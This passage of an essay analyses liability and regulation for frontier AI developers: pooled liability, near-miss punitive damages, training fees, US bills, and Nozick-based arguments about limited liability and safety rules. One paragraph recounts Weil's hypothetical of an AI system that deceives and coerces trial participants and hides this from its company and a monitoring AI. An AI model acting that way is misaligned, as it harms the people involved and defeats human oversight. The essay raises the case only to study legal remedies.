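This defence holds only if the cap exceeds the developer's own wealth, which was easier to achieve in 2024. The $20 billion that Trout later thought commercial insurers could cover is far less than Anthropic alone now has on hand. Suppose Anthropic did $65 billion of harm and had enough left after other creditors' claims to pay in full. With a $20 billion cap, its victims would receive $45 billion less. To leave no victim worse off, the cap would have to exceed what Alphabet and Meta could pay, which is hundreds of billions of dollars. No commercial insurer could back that sum, so most of it would have to come from the government or from the developers together.

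### Making competitors share the bill

The second layer of the nuclear scheme makes each operator pay for the others' accidents. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes applying this principle to AI, without a fixed limit on what each company pays. If one developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, all the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. Friedman bases the proposal on guaranty associations, through which American insurance companies pay the customers of a failed insurer.

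Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, so safer firms would owe less. A formula might estimate that risk from a company's computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. But such a formula measures size much better than safety, so a large, careful developer could owe more than a small, reckless one.

The scheme would give a careless firm's competitors a reason to interfere, although the firm itself would have no more to lose. The firm with $10 billion described earlier refuses to spend $20 million a year on halving a 0.1% risk of a $50 billion disaster, because the precaution saves it an expected $5 million a year. Under the scheme, its competitors would owe the other $40 billion if the disaster happened, so the precaution would save them an expected $20 million a year between them. They could offer to pay most of its cost and still gain, or refuse to share technology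 with the firm until it agreed to take the precaution.

Firms that expect other companies to pay for their disasters may become more reckless. Friedman's main safeguard is that the others pay nothing until the company at fault has exhausted its own assets. Friedman also considers having them pay sooner, because it might be better to keep a company in business if, say, it was close to a safety breakthrough. Those payments could be loans. If some recklessness remained, the losses would at least fall on companies able to do something about it instead of on strangers.

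Friedman wants developers to agree on safety standards, audits and the sharing of research, which could make collusion easier. Companies that meet to decide which models are too dangerous to release could also agree to delay costly improvements, or write standards that no newcomer could afford to meet. Friedman thinks genuine cooperation on safety would probably survive an antitrust challenge, but suggests that the law creating the scheme could include an explicit exemption. An exemption would remove the legal risk, but companies would still be tempted to collude. Limiting the exemption to testing and safety research, and having a regulator attend the meetings, would reduce the danger of price-fixing but add the kind of official supervision Friedman hoped to rely on less.

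Pooling losses among AI developers might be the only private way to cover a disaster costing several hundred billion dollars. But a catastrophe would probably lower the value of every developer just when they had to pay, and one company's failure could cause others to fail. Even the whole industry could not cover a loss close to the $16 trillion cost of Covid-19.

### Charging for near misses

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes collecting damages before a catastrophe, to avoid the problem of damages too large to pay afterwards. Courts would add punitive damages when an AI system caused minor harm in a way that suggested it could easily have caused far more.

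In Weil's example, a company asks an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining. It hides this from the company and from a second AI system meant to monitor it. The drug makes 100 participants ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe, which would have done $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm from that risk was therefore $2 billion. Divided among the 100 participants, this would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

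The $2 billion matches the risk only if every such deployment produces a lawsuit like this one. If only one in ten did, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk. A court could correct for this by awarding $20 billion, but the rarer such lawsuits are, the larger the award would have to be, until the developer could not pay it. A start-up could not pay even $2 billion. To deal with poorer firms, Weil would require more insurance for more dangerous models. A developer that no insurer or investor would back would not be allowed to deploy its model.

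Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, makes four criticisms of this use of punitive damages. American courts have never used them this way, and doing so might violate the constitutional guarantee of due process. Small accidents that reveal the risk of a large one may be hard to find. Juries' estimates of that risk would vary wildly. Developers would also learn little from such awards about how to be safer, so they might prefer to spend the money on lawyers.

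Weil accepts that the first problem is serious. Courts now generally require malice or recklessness before they punish a defendant, and they dislike awards many times larger than the actual harm, such as the award in the example, which is 200 times larger. A statute could change the rule on recklessness, but it could not override the Constitution. Weil answers the criticism about the quality of the estimates by arguing that regulators have to make them too, at least implicitly, when they decide how strict to be. A jury makes its estimate after seeing how the system failed, so it knows more than a regulator does beforehand. That is a fair point against regulators, but it does not answer Trout's last criticism, because a developer has to predict the jury's figure before anything has gone wrong.

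### A fee for every training run

Trout proposes that the government charge for the risk in advance. Developers above a certain level of computing power would pay a fee each time they trained a model, and the government would promise to pay for a disaster that no private insurer could cover. Nuclear operators once paid similar fees, but those depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not reduce them by running the plant more safely.

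The AI fee would depend on a regular survey of experts, who would estimate how likely various disasters were. To encourage honest answers, the government would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method in which people give their own estimates and predict what others will say. The government would pay most for answers that turned out to be more common than people predicted. Developers would take part even though they would want to make the risk look small, but the government could leave out a company's own estimate when setting that company's fee. The revenue from the fee would go towards safety research.

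The fee would change the $10 billion firm's incentives more than any form of liability could. The table assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of a $1 trillion disaster and a $300 million precaution that halves that risk. It also assumes that the firm is strictly liable and that insurers and experts can see whether it has taken the precaution.

| Arrangement | Yearly saving from the precaution |
|---|---|
| Limited liability as it is now | $5 million |
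| Liability capped at $200 billion, with full insurance | $100 million |
| Controller liability, where the controller can pay $500 billion | $255 million |
| Pooled liability, where competitors can pay $590 billion | $300 million, of which $295 million goes to the competitors |
| A fee equal to the expected harm | $500 million |

Only the fee makes the precaution clearly worthwhile, because its size depends on the harm and not on anyone's wealth. The firm's decision therefore depends on the experts' estimates of the risk, which nobody can check against a record of past disasters. If the experts put the yearly risk at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the saving would fall to $50 million and the firm would refuse the precaution.

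### Lawsuits or regulation first

van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, argued that if legislators had to choose, they should probably prefer regulation to tort law. They see lawsuits as a way to fill gaps until good regulation exists, and as a useful support for it afterwards. One of their reasons is the judgment-proof problem. Others are that cases can take years or even decades, most of them settle without creating any precedent, and judges sometimes refuse to impose what they regard as enormous liability.

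They also argue that companies can capture a single regulatory agency more easily than the courts of fifty states, and that rules can fall behind a fast-moving technology. Courts often treat breaking a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, so regulation and lawsuits can reinforce each other.

Weil replied three months later that lawsuits should come first. A regulator can order companies to follow known safety practices, but nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. Developers that only have to follow rules can stop there, but having to pay for all the harm they do would give them a reason to look for better methods. Weil also rejected Price-Anderson as a model. Engineers know how to run a nuclear plant safely, so that law could concentrate on compensation, but capping an AI developer's liability would weaken its reason to work out how to make its systems safe.

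van der Merwe and colleagues fear that strict liability would discourage useful innovation, since society gains more from AI than developers can charge for. Weil would rather subsidise the benefits directly than let developers off paying for the damage. Subsidies are better aimed in theory, though a legislature that finds it hard to measure AI's risks may find its benefits no easier.

Their positions are closer than they sound. Weil's insurance requirement would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model until an underwriter had approved it, which is in effect a licence issued by an insurer instead of an official. An underwriter loses money if it approves a reckless company, which is a good reason to trust its judgment. But like the developer, it can lose only so much, because its losses stop at the policy limit. So for the largest disasters, the case for regulation first is stronger,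 unless near misses turn out to be common and courts punish them.

### Bills in Congress

American legislators are pursuing both approaches. By September 2026, members of the House and Senate had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. The CLAIM Act, proposed by Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is the closest to the concerns of involuntary creditors. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has proposed a separate framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

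Some Republicans also want wider liability. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push for civil and criminal penalties on an advanced model's makers, as well as its users, when somebody misuses the model.

Other proposals would protect developers. In 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would shield them from some lawsuits over AI tools used by doctors, lawyers and other professionals, provided they published information about how their models work. Van der Merwe and colleagues had warned against such shields because if meeting certain conditions protects a company from lawsuits, it has less reason to do more than those conditions require.

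According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, a bipartisan House draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. But it would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Courts would have to decide whether that phrase covered, for example, a state law on punitive damages for near misses.

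Bills not passed before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, and they are preparing bills on independent testing, consumer protection and companies' liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). President Trump could still veto these bills. Making it easier to sue a developer would help victims whose claims now fail in court, but it would not by itself give them a claim on the developer's owners.

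### Harms beyond every scheme

No arrangement can compensate people for a disaster that overwhelms developers, insurers and governments together. Trout notes that a government is as judgment-proof as a company when the risk is to humanity's survival. A fee on training could still make developers more careful, because they pay it before any disaster, but the government could not pay the compensation promised with it.

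Near-miss damages also fail if the first serious accident is the catastrophe. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) calls this a central weakness of the proposal. If a system behaved well until it could do enormous damage, courts would have no earlier case in which to punish the developer. Developers might also fix the faults that cause small accidents and leave more dangerous faults in place.

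Some harms would never lead to a successful lawsuit. If AI-generated falsehoods help to swing an election, no voter can show an injury that a court would compensate. In another of Weil's examples, Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese laboratories catch up, OpenAI rushes in response, and its next system hurts someone. Meta's decision contributed to the injury, but no court would make Meta pay for it. Controllers, insurers and competitors would owe nothing either, since they pay only when the company is liable.

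Developers can also move to countries with weaker rules. A victim might win a judgment against such a company and find that it owns nothing in the victim's country. A treaty could require countries to enforce one another's judgments, but Weil doubts that the United States and China would agree to one.

Governments are even harder to influence through liability. The law usually protects them from lawsuits, and officials worry more about politics than about damages that taxpayers would pay. If a government took over the leading AI laboratories, no private owner would be left to bear the loss.

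## Whether a firm that cannot compensate can claim freedom from safety rules

Until a legislature adopts one of these schemes, the owners of AI developers keep the full protection of limited liability. Premise 5 holds that this should count against a developer that objects to safety regulation. The step from money to rights is a moral one, and in full it looks like this:

1. A company that calls a safety rule a violation of its liberty is claiming the freedom to decide for itself how much risk to impose on strangers.
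2. That freedom is defensible only if someone who profits from the risk will answer for the harm.
3. When the harm exceeds the company's means, nobody answers for all of it, because the company cannot pay and its owners do not have to.
4. The company's claim against rules that aim to prevent such harm is therefore weaker than the same claim from someone who would pay.

Step 1 fits most objections to tests, audits and licences, and step 3 describes present law. Step 2 is the one that needs defending. Some people go further and say that a company with limited liability cannot coherently claim freedom from safety rules. That could mean any of four things:

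- The two claims contradict each other.
- The company is unfairly keeping a benefit while refusing the burden that goes with it.
- Freedom to impose risk has a condition, which is being able to answer for the harm, and the company does not meet it.
- Safety rules replace the deterrence that limited liability removes, so they take away only choices that a fully liable owner would not have made.

### Is there a contradiction?

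If a developer claims that its owners owe victims nothing beyond their stake and that the state may not inspect its models, a legal system can grant both claims. Most software companies, for example, have had both limited liability and very little safety regulation for decades.

The developer contradicts itself only if it also holds a principle such as that nobody may make strangers bear the costs of what they do. Someone who opposes regulation on that principle has to explain why a company's victims should bear costs that its owners could pay. But they can answer without accepting any safety rule. Rothbard condemned limited liability for torts in his footnote, and Kinsella denies that passive shareholders are responsible for the harm. The charge of contradiction can therefore count against a particular opponent, but it fails as a general argument for regulation.

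### Keeping the benefit and refusing the burden

A company could accept limited liability and reject safety rules without being inconsistent, but still be unfair. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart suggested that people who restrain themselves so that a joint arrangement can benefit everyone have a right to similar restraint from others who benefit. John Rawls called this the principle of fairness. Under this principle, companies that gain from limited liability should accept safety rules, since the public puts up with limited liability.

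In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, a libertarian defence of a minimal state, Nozick (1974) attacks the principle with an example. A man's 364 neighbours set up a public address system and assign each adult a day to provide music, news and funny stories. The man has sometimes opened his window to listen. His turn comes after 138 days. Nozick thinks he has no duty to take it, since he never agreed to the scheme and may prefer one free day to a whole year of broadcasts. Nozick also thinks that somebody who throws a book into the man's house can't then demand payment for it.

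These examples do not help a company much. The broadcasts reached the man whether he wanted them or not, whereas limited liability protects people who chose to set up a company or buy its shares and could have formed a partnership instead.

The burden that goes with the benefit is harder to identify. Under limited liability, everyone, including shareholders, gives up a claim on the owners of any company that injures them. If a chemical plant poisons someone who owns shares in an AI developer, she can't collect from the plant's owners. Shareholders can therefore argue that they already bear their share of the burden.

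This reply is good among people who endanger one another about equally, but poor for a developer that could injure millions of people who own no company and could never do it comparable harm. They lose a claim they might need in exchange for a protection they will not use. Fairness is a reason for the developer to give them something in return, but not necessarily safety rules, since a tax that paid for a victims' fund might be just as fair. The unfairness reading therefore supports some burden on the company, but it takes another argument to show that the burden should be regulation.

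### Being able to answer for the harm

Nozick asks why the law should not let people do anything to others as long as they pay full compensation afterwards. Part of his answer is that some injuries may be impossible to compensate, and that for others, the person who owes compensation may not have the money. If no one could compensate an injury, a rule that allowed the act on condition of payment would in effect forbid it.

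Risky acts are more difficult, because most of them do no harm. Nozick thinks the law can prohibit such an act, allow it if the person pays anyone harmed, or allow it if the person pays everyone exposed to the danger. Under the last two options, some people will have neither the money nor the insurance to pay, and Nozick is torn about whether to let them act. He asks, "Why should some have to bear the costs of others' freedom?" But he also thinks that a society that banned every risk that wasn't financially covered would hardly be free, because an enormous number of ordinary actions put other people in some danger.

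He does not fully resolve this, but he comes much closer to step 2 when he discusses pollution. If aircraft noise lowers the value of houses near an airport, the flights should continue only if their benefits exceed that loss, and those who benefit (the airport, the airlines and ultimately the passengers) should compensate the homeowners. An activity that could not cover this compensation should stop, unless someone who values it donates the difference. A company that keeps the profits of a dangerous project and leaves strangers with the losses has not met this requirement, even if the project's benefits were large enough to cover those losses.

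Nozick belongs to a tradition that starts from John Locke's idea that people have natural rights over themselves and their property. Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, argues that this tradition can restrict risky activity too much or too little. Pollution crosses other people's boundaries, so Lockean rights forbid far more of it than supporters of laissez-faire usually want. But the same rights may forbid too little when someone imposes a risk that never causes damage. *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem* illustrates the first problem with fire. If smoke that might slightly irritate a stranger's skin violates the stranger's rights, nobody may light a fire without the consent of everyone it might affect.

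Appealing to natural rights creates a problem for a developer, because everyone else has them too. If even small risks violate rights, the developer needs permission from millions of people. If risks violate nobody's rights until they cause harm, the developer may do something extremely dangerous while the public can only wait to see whether it is harmed. Nozick conceded that he could not find a principled line between these extremes. Neither extreme gives the developer the right it wants, to take the risks it judges reasonable.

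The German economist Walter Eucken arrived at a version of step 2 by thinking about markets instead of natural rights. Eucken led the Freiburg school, a group of economists and lawyers who sought a middle way between laissez-faire and central planning and helped shape West German policy after the Second World War. He held that whoever takes the profit must also bear the loss. According to *Walter Eucken's Principles of Economic Policy Today* (van Suntum, Böhm and colleagues, 2011), this principle of liability was one of seven that he thought a competitive economy needs, along with private property and freedom of contract. He applied it mainly to company law and wanted majority shareholders to be fully liable, which is close to what Mendelson proposed half a century later.

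Eucken did not treat economic freedoms as absolute. He supported freedom of contract only as far as it was compatible with competition, so it included no right to form a cartel. On this view, an owner who demands freedom of enterprise without liability is asking for one part of a system whose parts depend on each other. Eucken also listed correcting externalities as a separate task for the state, which suggests that he did not expect liability to correct them all. He wanted an economy that worked well and limited private power. His principles are a good reason not to design an economy around freedom without liability, but they do not by themselves show that a company's owners have lost a moral right.

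A third approach is contractualism, which judges an act by whether people could reasonably reject the principle that allows it. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, finds that what we owe to people severely harmed by risky but very useful activities depends on how contractualism handles risk. In one version, people's objections depend on their chances before anyone is hurt. Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of killing a million of the 340 million people in the United States. Each person then faces a yearly risk of one in 340,000, which many might accept in return for better medicine. In the rival version, the objections of those who end up hurt count, and these are much stronger, especially if nobody compensates their families.

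Each of these approaches gives some support to step 2, but not as a condition that anyone must meet before taking any risk. Step 2 is more plausible as a matter of degree: the more harm a person might do without being able to compensate for it, the more say others should have over whether and how that person takes the risk. The condition reading is defensible in this form, and it applies to anyone who cannot pay, whether or not they have limited liability.

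### What the public would owe a company it stopped

One part of Nozick's theory seems useful to developers. He argues that people who forbid a risky act must sometimes compensate the person they stop. His example is an epileptic who might drive for a lifetime without hurting anyone. In a society that depends on cars, a driving ban is a serious disadvantage, so the people it makes safer should compensate the driver, perhaps by paying for taxis. A developer could likewise argue that the public should pay if it wants a model held back.

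Nozick rejects this argument for a very similar case, in which a manufacturer wants to use an efficient process that is very risky but harmless if all goes well. He asks whether the people living nearby must compensate the manufacturer for not using it, and answers "Surely not." An epileptic who is barred from driving loses a normal part of almost everyone's life, whereas the manufacturer loses only its most profitable option and can still earn money in other ways.

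Suppose a developer would earn $2 billion by releasing a model now and $1.5 billion by releasing it after a year of testing. Nozick's principle does not entitle the developer to the $500 million it would lose by waiting. The developer also could not demand what frightened people would have paid it to wait. All they gain from the delay is less danger from the developer, and Nozick thinks people who gain only that owe no more than compensation for a genuine disadvantage.

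Some individuals may have a better claim. Nozick is willing to consider compensation for someone who can earn a living only through the dangerous process. By similar reasoning, a blind person who relies on an AI system to read might deserve a replacement if a regulator withdrew it.

Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, called the principle's solution to risky acts "radically mistaken", and Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that this attempt fails at every step. If no state is justified, then none has the authority to license AI models or to limit owners' liability to strangers. A company that wants to keep its charter would therefore have difficulty using this argument.

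### Rules in place of liability

Economists have a different reason for step 4, which does not depend on anyone's view of natural rights. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four things that determine whether lawsuits or safety rules control a danger better:

- whether the authorities or the people running the activity know more about its risks
- whether those people could pay for all the harm
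- whether they might never face a lawsuit
- how much each system costs to run.

A firm's inability to pay for harm and its chance of escaping lawsuits are both reasons to regulate it. AI developers do have a real argument against regulation, because they usually understand their models better than any official does, and liability lets them choose their own precautions. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), compares regulation by an official who knows too little with liability for injurers who may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. In the model, either system can turn out better, but using both is generally better than relying on one.

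An owner who had to pay for all the harm of a $1 trillion disaster would buy the $300 million precaution discussed earlier, because it prevents an average of $500 million in harm a year. A law that makes the $10 billion firm buy it therefore takes away only the freedom to save money at other people's expense. If the precaution cost $600 million and prevented no more harm, even a fully liable owner would refuse it, and the firm could fairly complain about a law that required it.

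So the substitution reading holds up, and it limits how strict a rule may be. A safety rule should not require more than a well-informed owner would do if they had to pay for everything. Regulators will sometimes overestimate a danger and require a precaution that costs more than it saves. The firm could then rightly object that the regulator had misjudged the risk, but that is different from claiming freedom from safety rules.

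If a disaster is small enough that the owners could have paid for all the harm, safety rules replace the deterrence lost to limited liability. In the $1 trillion case, they mostly make up for the owners' inability to pay.

### Does the company hold the protection at all?

A developer can object that the argument confuses the company with its shareholders. Limited liability protects shareholders, but the company claiming freedom from regulation is itself liable for all the damage.

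Limited liability is relevant to a company's claim to freedom whether that claim belongs to its owners or to the company itself. If the claim is the owners' claim to use their property as they choose, then it matters what they would owe if the company caused harm. If the claim is the company's own, the company still benefits from limited liability, because people invest more readily when their other property is safe. The Canadian income trusts raised more money once their investors had this protection.

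The objection is much stronger when the freedom at stake belongs to people other than the company's owners. A researcher who works for a developer and wants to publish a discovery may own no shares. Limited liability does not protect her against a claim for her own carelessness, so her employer's charter is no reason to discount her interest in publishing. Nor is it a reason to discount customers' interest in using a model. A company may speak for these people as well as for its owners, and its charter does not weaken that part of its case.

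### Does the argument prove too much?

Any driver could cause an accident that does more damage than they could pay for, such as a collision with a fuel tanker in a tunnel. If inability to pay weakens a claim to liberty, it weakens every driver's claim too.

Drivers need a licence and usually insurance, must obey speed limits, and in many places must have their cars inspected. Hardly anyone thinks these rules violate drivers' rights. The comparison therefore supports safety regulation for AI developers, unless developers are less dangerous than drivers.

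The amount of unpaid harm also differs. Suppose a driver has a one in 100,000 chance each year of doing $5 million more damage than the driver and an insurer can pay. The unpaid harm averages $50 a year. For the $10 billion firm with a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the average is $990 million, about as much as for 20 million such drivers. Many everyday activities, such as cooking, leave so little harm unpaid that a licence would cost more than it saved.

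Another difference is whether the people at risk can impose similar risks in return. Nozick discusses a suggestion by the legal philosopher Charles Fried that people might agree to let one another impose normal risks of death, because each gets the same freedom in return. Drivers, for example, endanger other drivers and gain the use of the roads. Nozick points out that even this exchange is unfair to some people, such as a child who dies in an accident before ever having driven. A frontier AI developer is much further from a fair exchange, since almost nobody it endangers can impose a similar risk on it.

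The developer can answer that people get something else in return, such as new medicines or cheaper services. These benefits are a good reason to allow AI development. Nozick notes that societies allow trains, which endanger passers-by, because trains are worth having, but forbid games of Russian roulette that pose an equally small risk. However, the benefits do not show that the company alone should decide whether the risk is worth taking, since it would receive much of the gain and bear little of the loss from a catastrophe.

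### A rule that legislatures chose for everyone's benefit

Legislatures adopted limited liability openly, hoping that investment would make the public richer, and a company that uses it has broken no promise. Owners who incorporated under these terms might reasonably complain if critics now held them to an unwritten condition.

This weakens the charge of unfairness, but it does not help a company that claims a right no legislature may override for the public good. Limited liability lets owners keep money that accident victims would otherwise receive, and it is justified by its general benefit. Anyone who accepts that justification accepts that public benefit can justify leaving some people worse protected, so they can hardly reject a safety rule simply because it is justified in the same way. They can still argue, perhaps correctly, that the particular rule does more harm than good.

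This reply would not work against Kinsella's followers. They think shareholders owed nothing in the first place, so they do not need to defend limited liability as serving the public good. They would still have to deal with the company's own inability to pay.

### If the problem is unpaid harm, why not fix liability?

A libertarian might accept everything so far but conclude that if companies are careless because they do not pay for all the damage they cause, the law should make them pay, through unlimited liability or compulsory insurance. On this view, regulation would punish companies for a defect in the law of damages and put officials in charge of decisions that developers understand better.

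Full liability is a serious alternative to safety rules for disasters that owners or insurers could cover. It leaves developers free to choose their own precautions, and an owner who sincerely offers to accept it has a better claim to be left alone than one who does not. But no one can rely on this reform until it is in place. A developer that opposes licensing on the grounds that liability would be better, and then opposes liability because it would frighten investors, is defending a system with neither.

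For larger disasters, accepting liability instead of regulation does not work even in principle, which is one reason van der Merwe and colleagues would not let liability replace regulation. An honest offer to accept liability should therefore affect how much regulation a developer faces, but not exempt it completely.

### Deaths that no payment can repair

If an AI system killed a million people, whether the developer's shareholders had limited liability would make no difference to the victims. This may be the most damaging objection to an argument based on unpaid compensation, because these are the disasters people most want to prevent.

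Nozick suggests that where nobody can compensate the dead, the next best thing might be to pay everyone for the risk while they are alive. In the earlier example, the firm creates a 0.1% yearly chance of a million deaths. If people would accept $10 for each one-in-a-million risk of dying, the firm would owe each American about $29 a year. The total would be $10 billion a year, equal to all the firm's assets.

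He also considers letting the victims' heirs collect. People could sell their rights to this payment in advance to get some benefit from it while alive. But no actual victim would receive full compensation, and the scheme could not compensate for extinction, which would leave no one to pay or collect.

The objection is right about the largest disasters. The case for preventing a disaster that would kill a million people rests on those deaths, and it would be just as strong if every shareholder had unlimited liability. Limited liability plays only a secondary role there, by ruling out the defence that the developer should be free to take the risk because it will compensate for any damage. For disasters that mainly destroy property and income, the main argument for safety rules is still that victims would go uncompensated.

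### A company that gives up the protection

Owners can do without limited liability, as those of American Express did until 1965. They could trade as a partnership or make a binding promise to cover whatever the company cannot pay. Suppose the owners of the $10 billion firm did this and had $40 billion between them. Nobody could then accuse them of keeping the benefit of limited liability while refusing the burden that comes with it. They could pay for a $50 billion disaster and would have a strong financial reason to prevent one. For harms up to that size, the argument gives a regulator no reason to trust them less than any other rich person who does something dangerous.

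A regulator would still want proof that the owners had the money and would not shelter it, as Hansmann and Kraakman worried they might. The waiver would also leave $950 billion of a $1 trillion disaster unpaid. A legislature could let developers choose between lighter rules with a waiver and stricter rules without one, provided the lighter rules applied only to dangers whose damage the owners could pay for.

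### A fully insured company

A firm could also meet the condition through insurance rather than its own wealth, but nobody sells the policy it would need. If an insurer could assess the danger accurately and covered the whole $1 trillion, the firm would pay for the $300 million precaution to reduce its premium. The insurer would then be acting as a private regulator.

Nozick gives a reason why even full insurance might not be enough. Someone who hears that a stranger received $2,000 for a broken arm may think the stranger was lucky. But if somebody said he might break that person's arm next month and would pay $2,000 if he did, the person would spend the month miserable, listening for noises behind them. An attacker compensates only the people he attacks, so everyone else who feared an attack would receive nothing. For Nozick, this is a reason to prohibit assaults rather than allow them on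 condition that victims are compensated.

The fear of an AI catastrophe could similarly burden people whom the catastrophe never harms. But Nozick accepts that people might not fear an act that carries only a small chance of injury, and public fear can be a poor guide to danger. A regulator who relied on fear alone could forbid almost any unfamiliar technology. Insurance should therefore remove most of the case for regulating dangers to property, but much less of the case for regulating dangers to life.

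### A very rich company

Alphabet could pay for a disaster on the scale of Deepwater Horizon, but a start-up with $5 billion could not. If both do the same research with the same precautions, the argument implies that Alphabet has a stronger liberty claim against rules aimed at such a disaster, only because it is richer.

A law that exempted companies rich enough to compensate victims would treat rich and poor companies differently even when they put people in equal danger. It would also push research into the largest companies. Eucken would have disliked this as much as limited liability, because his principles also included open markets and action against monopolies. A better law would set the same safety standards for all companies that create the same danger, and let smaller ones meet any financial requirement through insurance or a shared fund. Wealth would still count in a company's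 favour when the only issue was whether victims would be paid.

Even Alphabet could not pay for a pandemic. For harms that large, the difference between a rich developer and a poor one almost disappears.

### A non-profit laboratory

Suppose a charity with $50 million publishes a model that does $5 billion of damage. Even if the charity pays out everything it has, the victims are left $4.95 billion short. The charity has no shareholders and nobody took a profit, so there is nobody to bear the loss under Eucken's principle that whoever profits should also bear the loss. Its founders and donors do not owe its debts, but they did not keep any gains either, so it would be odd to accuse them of benefiting at the victims' expense.

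The victims need the money just as much, however, and the charity's assets give it no more reason to be careful than the assets of a company of the same size would. Its staff may take care because they believe in its mission, but they may also believe in it so strongly that they underestimate the danger. Because the charity cannot pay, the argument supports the same testing requirements for it.

### An individual who releases a model

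A programmer who publishes a dangerous model without forming a company has no limited liability, so only an inability to pay compensation can weaken their claim to freedom from safety rules.

Nozick's principle of compensation gives the programmer a stronger claim than a large developer. A testing requirement that costs $1 million is a small expense for Alphabet but would amount to a complete ban for the programmer. If the programmer publishes software for a living, the people who gain from the requirement might owe some help, much as they would owe the epileptic a taxi. A public laboratory could test the model for free, though the programmer would still have to wait for the results.

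### Which safety rules the argument supports

The argument completely defeats a company's claim that it alone may decide how much risk of uncompensated harm to impose on everyone else. It only weakens some other liberty claims. A company still has a claim not to face rules whose burdens outweigh their benefits, that favour its competitors, or that officials can apply however they like. People who could pay for all the harm they cause have that claim too, and limited liability does not weaken it.

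Duties to report accidents and submit to audits are the easiest to justify, because they cost little, leave the company free to run its business, and provide information that lawsuits and insurance depend on. A requirement to carry insurance or hold money in reserve directly addresses harm the company could not otherwise pay for, so the argument supports it wherever insurers will sell enough cover.

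Blocking a model's release is a much greater restriction. Suppose a one-year delay would cost a developer and its customers $10 billion. Even a fully liable owner would accept the delay only if it reduced the expected loss by more than $10 billion. For a $1 trillion disaster, the delay would have to lower the probability by more than one percentage point. A regulator should therefore need strong evidence about the particular model before blocking its release. Anthropic's draft bill has two thresholds, 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion of damage. The argument supports the first better, because a leading developer could pay for $1 billion of damage.

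Regulators may also have to consider the combined risk from many companies. Nozick noticed that acts which are each safe enough to allow can be dangerous together, and that banning all of them would be too strict. If 50 developers each had a 0.01% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, there would be about a 0.5% chance each year that at least one of them did. Somebody would have to choose which activities could continue, and Nozick could find no private person or group with the right to do so. A public licensing body could make that choice under published rules.

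The argument does not support rules about harms that a company can easily pay for, or about matters such as a chatbot's political opinions. It is also weak against claims to free expression. People can publish a pamphlet without showing that they could pay for the damage if it caused a riot, because the usual reasons for free speech do not depend on the speaker's ability to compensate anyone. A developer publishing a paper about its methods can rely on those reasons. They apply much less clearly to a model that can break into computers for a user, since the danger comes from what the system does and not from persuading anyone of an idea.

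## Whether courts may count limited liability against a company's rights

American courts have already ruled on a version of the privilege argument in cases about election spending. For twenty years the Supreme Court accepted limited liability as part of the reason for restricting companies' political speech, and then it reversed itself. The reversal makes it hard to justify restricting AI developers' speech by citing their owners' limited liability. But most safety rules restrict conduct, and a state can usually defend those without mentioning limited liability.

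### From *Austin* to *Citizens United*

In 1985 the Michigan Chamber of Commerce wanted to buy a newspaper advertisement supporting a candidate for the state legislature. The chamber was a non-profit corporation with more than 8,000 members, three-quarters of them for-profit companies. Michigan law made it a felony for a corporation to pay for such an advertisement from its general funds, though the chamber could have used a separate fund of political donations. The chamber sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against it in *Austin v. Michigan State Chamber of Commerce* (1990).

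Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the majority, accepted that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers corporations. Michigan therefore needed a compelling reason for its ban, and the ban had to be closely fitted to that reason. Marshall found one as follows:

1. State law gives corporations special advantages, including limited liability and perpetual life, which help them attract money.
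2. The money in a company's treasury reflects the decisions of investors and customers, not public support for the company's political ideas.
3. A company that spends this money on elections can gain influence out of proportion to the support for its ideas.
4. Preventing that distortion is a compelling reason to restrict the spending.

Marshall stressed that the ban was justified because the state had helped companies to accumulate their wealth, and that wealth alone did not justify it. Michigan could therefore leave unincorporated labour unions free to spend. The FEC, which enforces federal election law, explains in its summary of the case that unions could also build up wealth but did not have limited liability or perpetual life.

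Marshall objected that limited liability helps companies raise money, whereas the argument about AI is that it leaves accident victims unpaid. Even a company rich enough to compensate anyone it might injure would have faced the same ban.

Justice Antonin Scalia dissented. He agreed that protecting owners' personal assets is a special advantage that the state need not grant, so he accepted something close to premise 2. But governments also give out tax breaks, contracts, jobs and cash, and Scalia thought it elementary that they cannot demand "the forfeiture of First Amendment rights" in return. He also argued that companies' wealth could not justify the ban, unless the state could also stop rich individuals from endorsing candidates. He thought both arguments were bad and that the majority could not make a good one by combining them. He added that the ban covered small companies with little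 money, and that it covered all of a company's assets, including those that did not come from its legal advantages.

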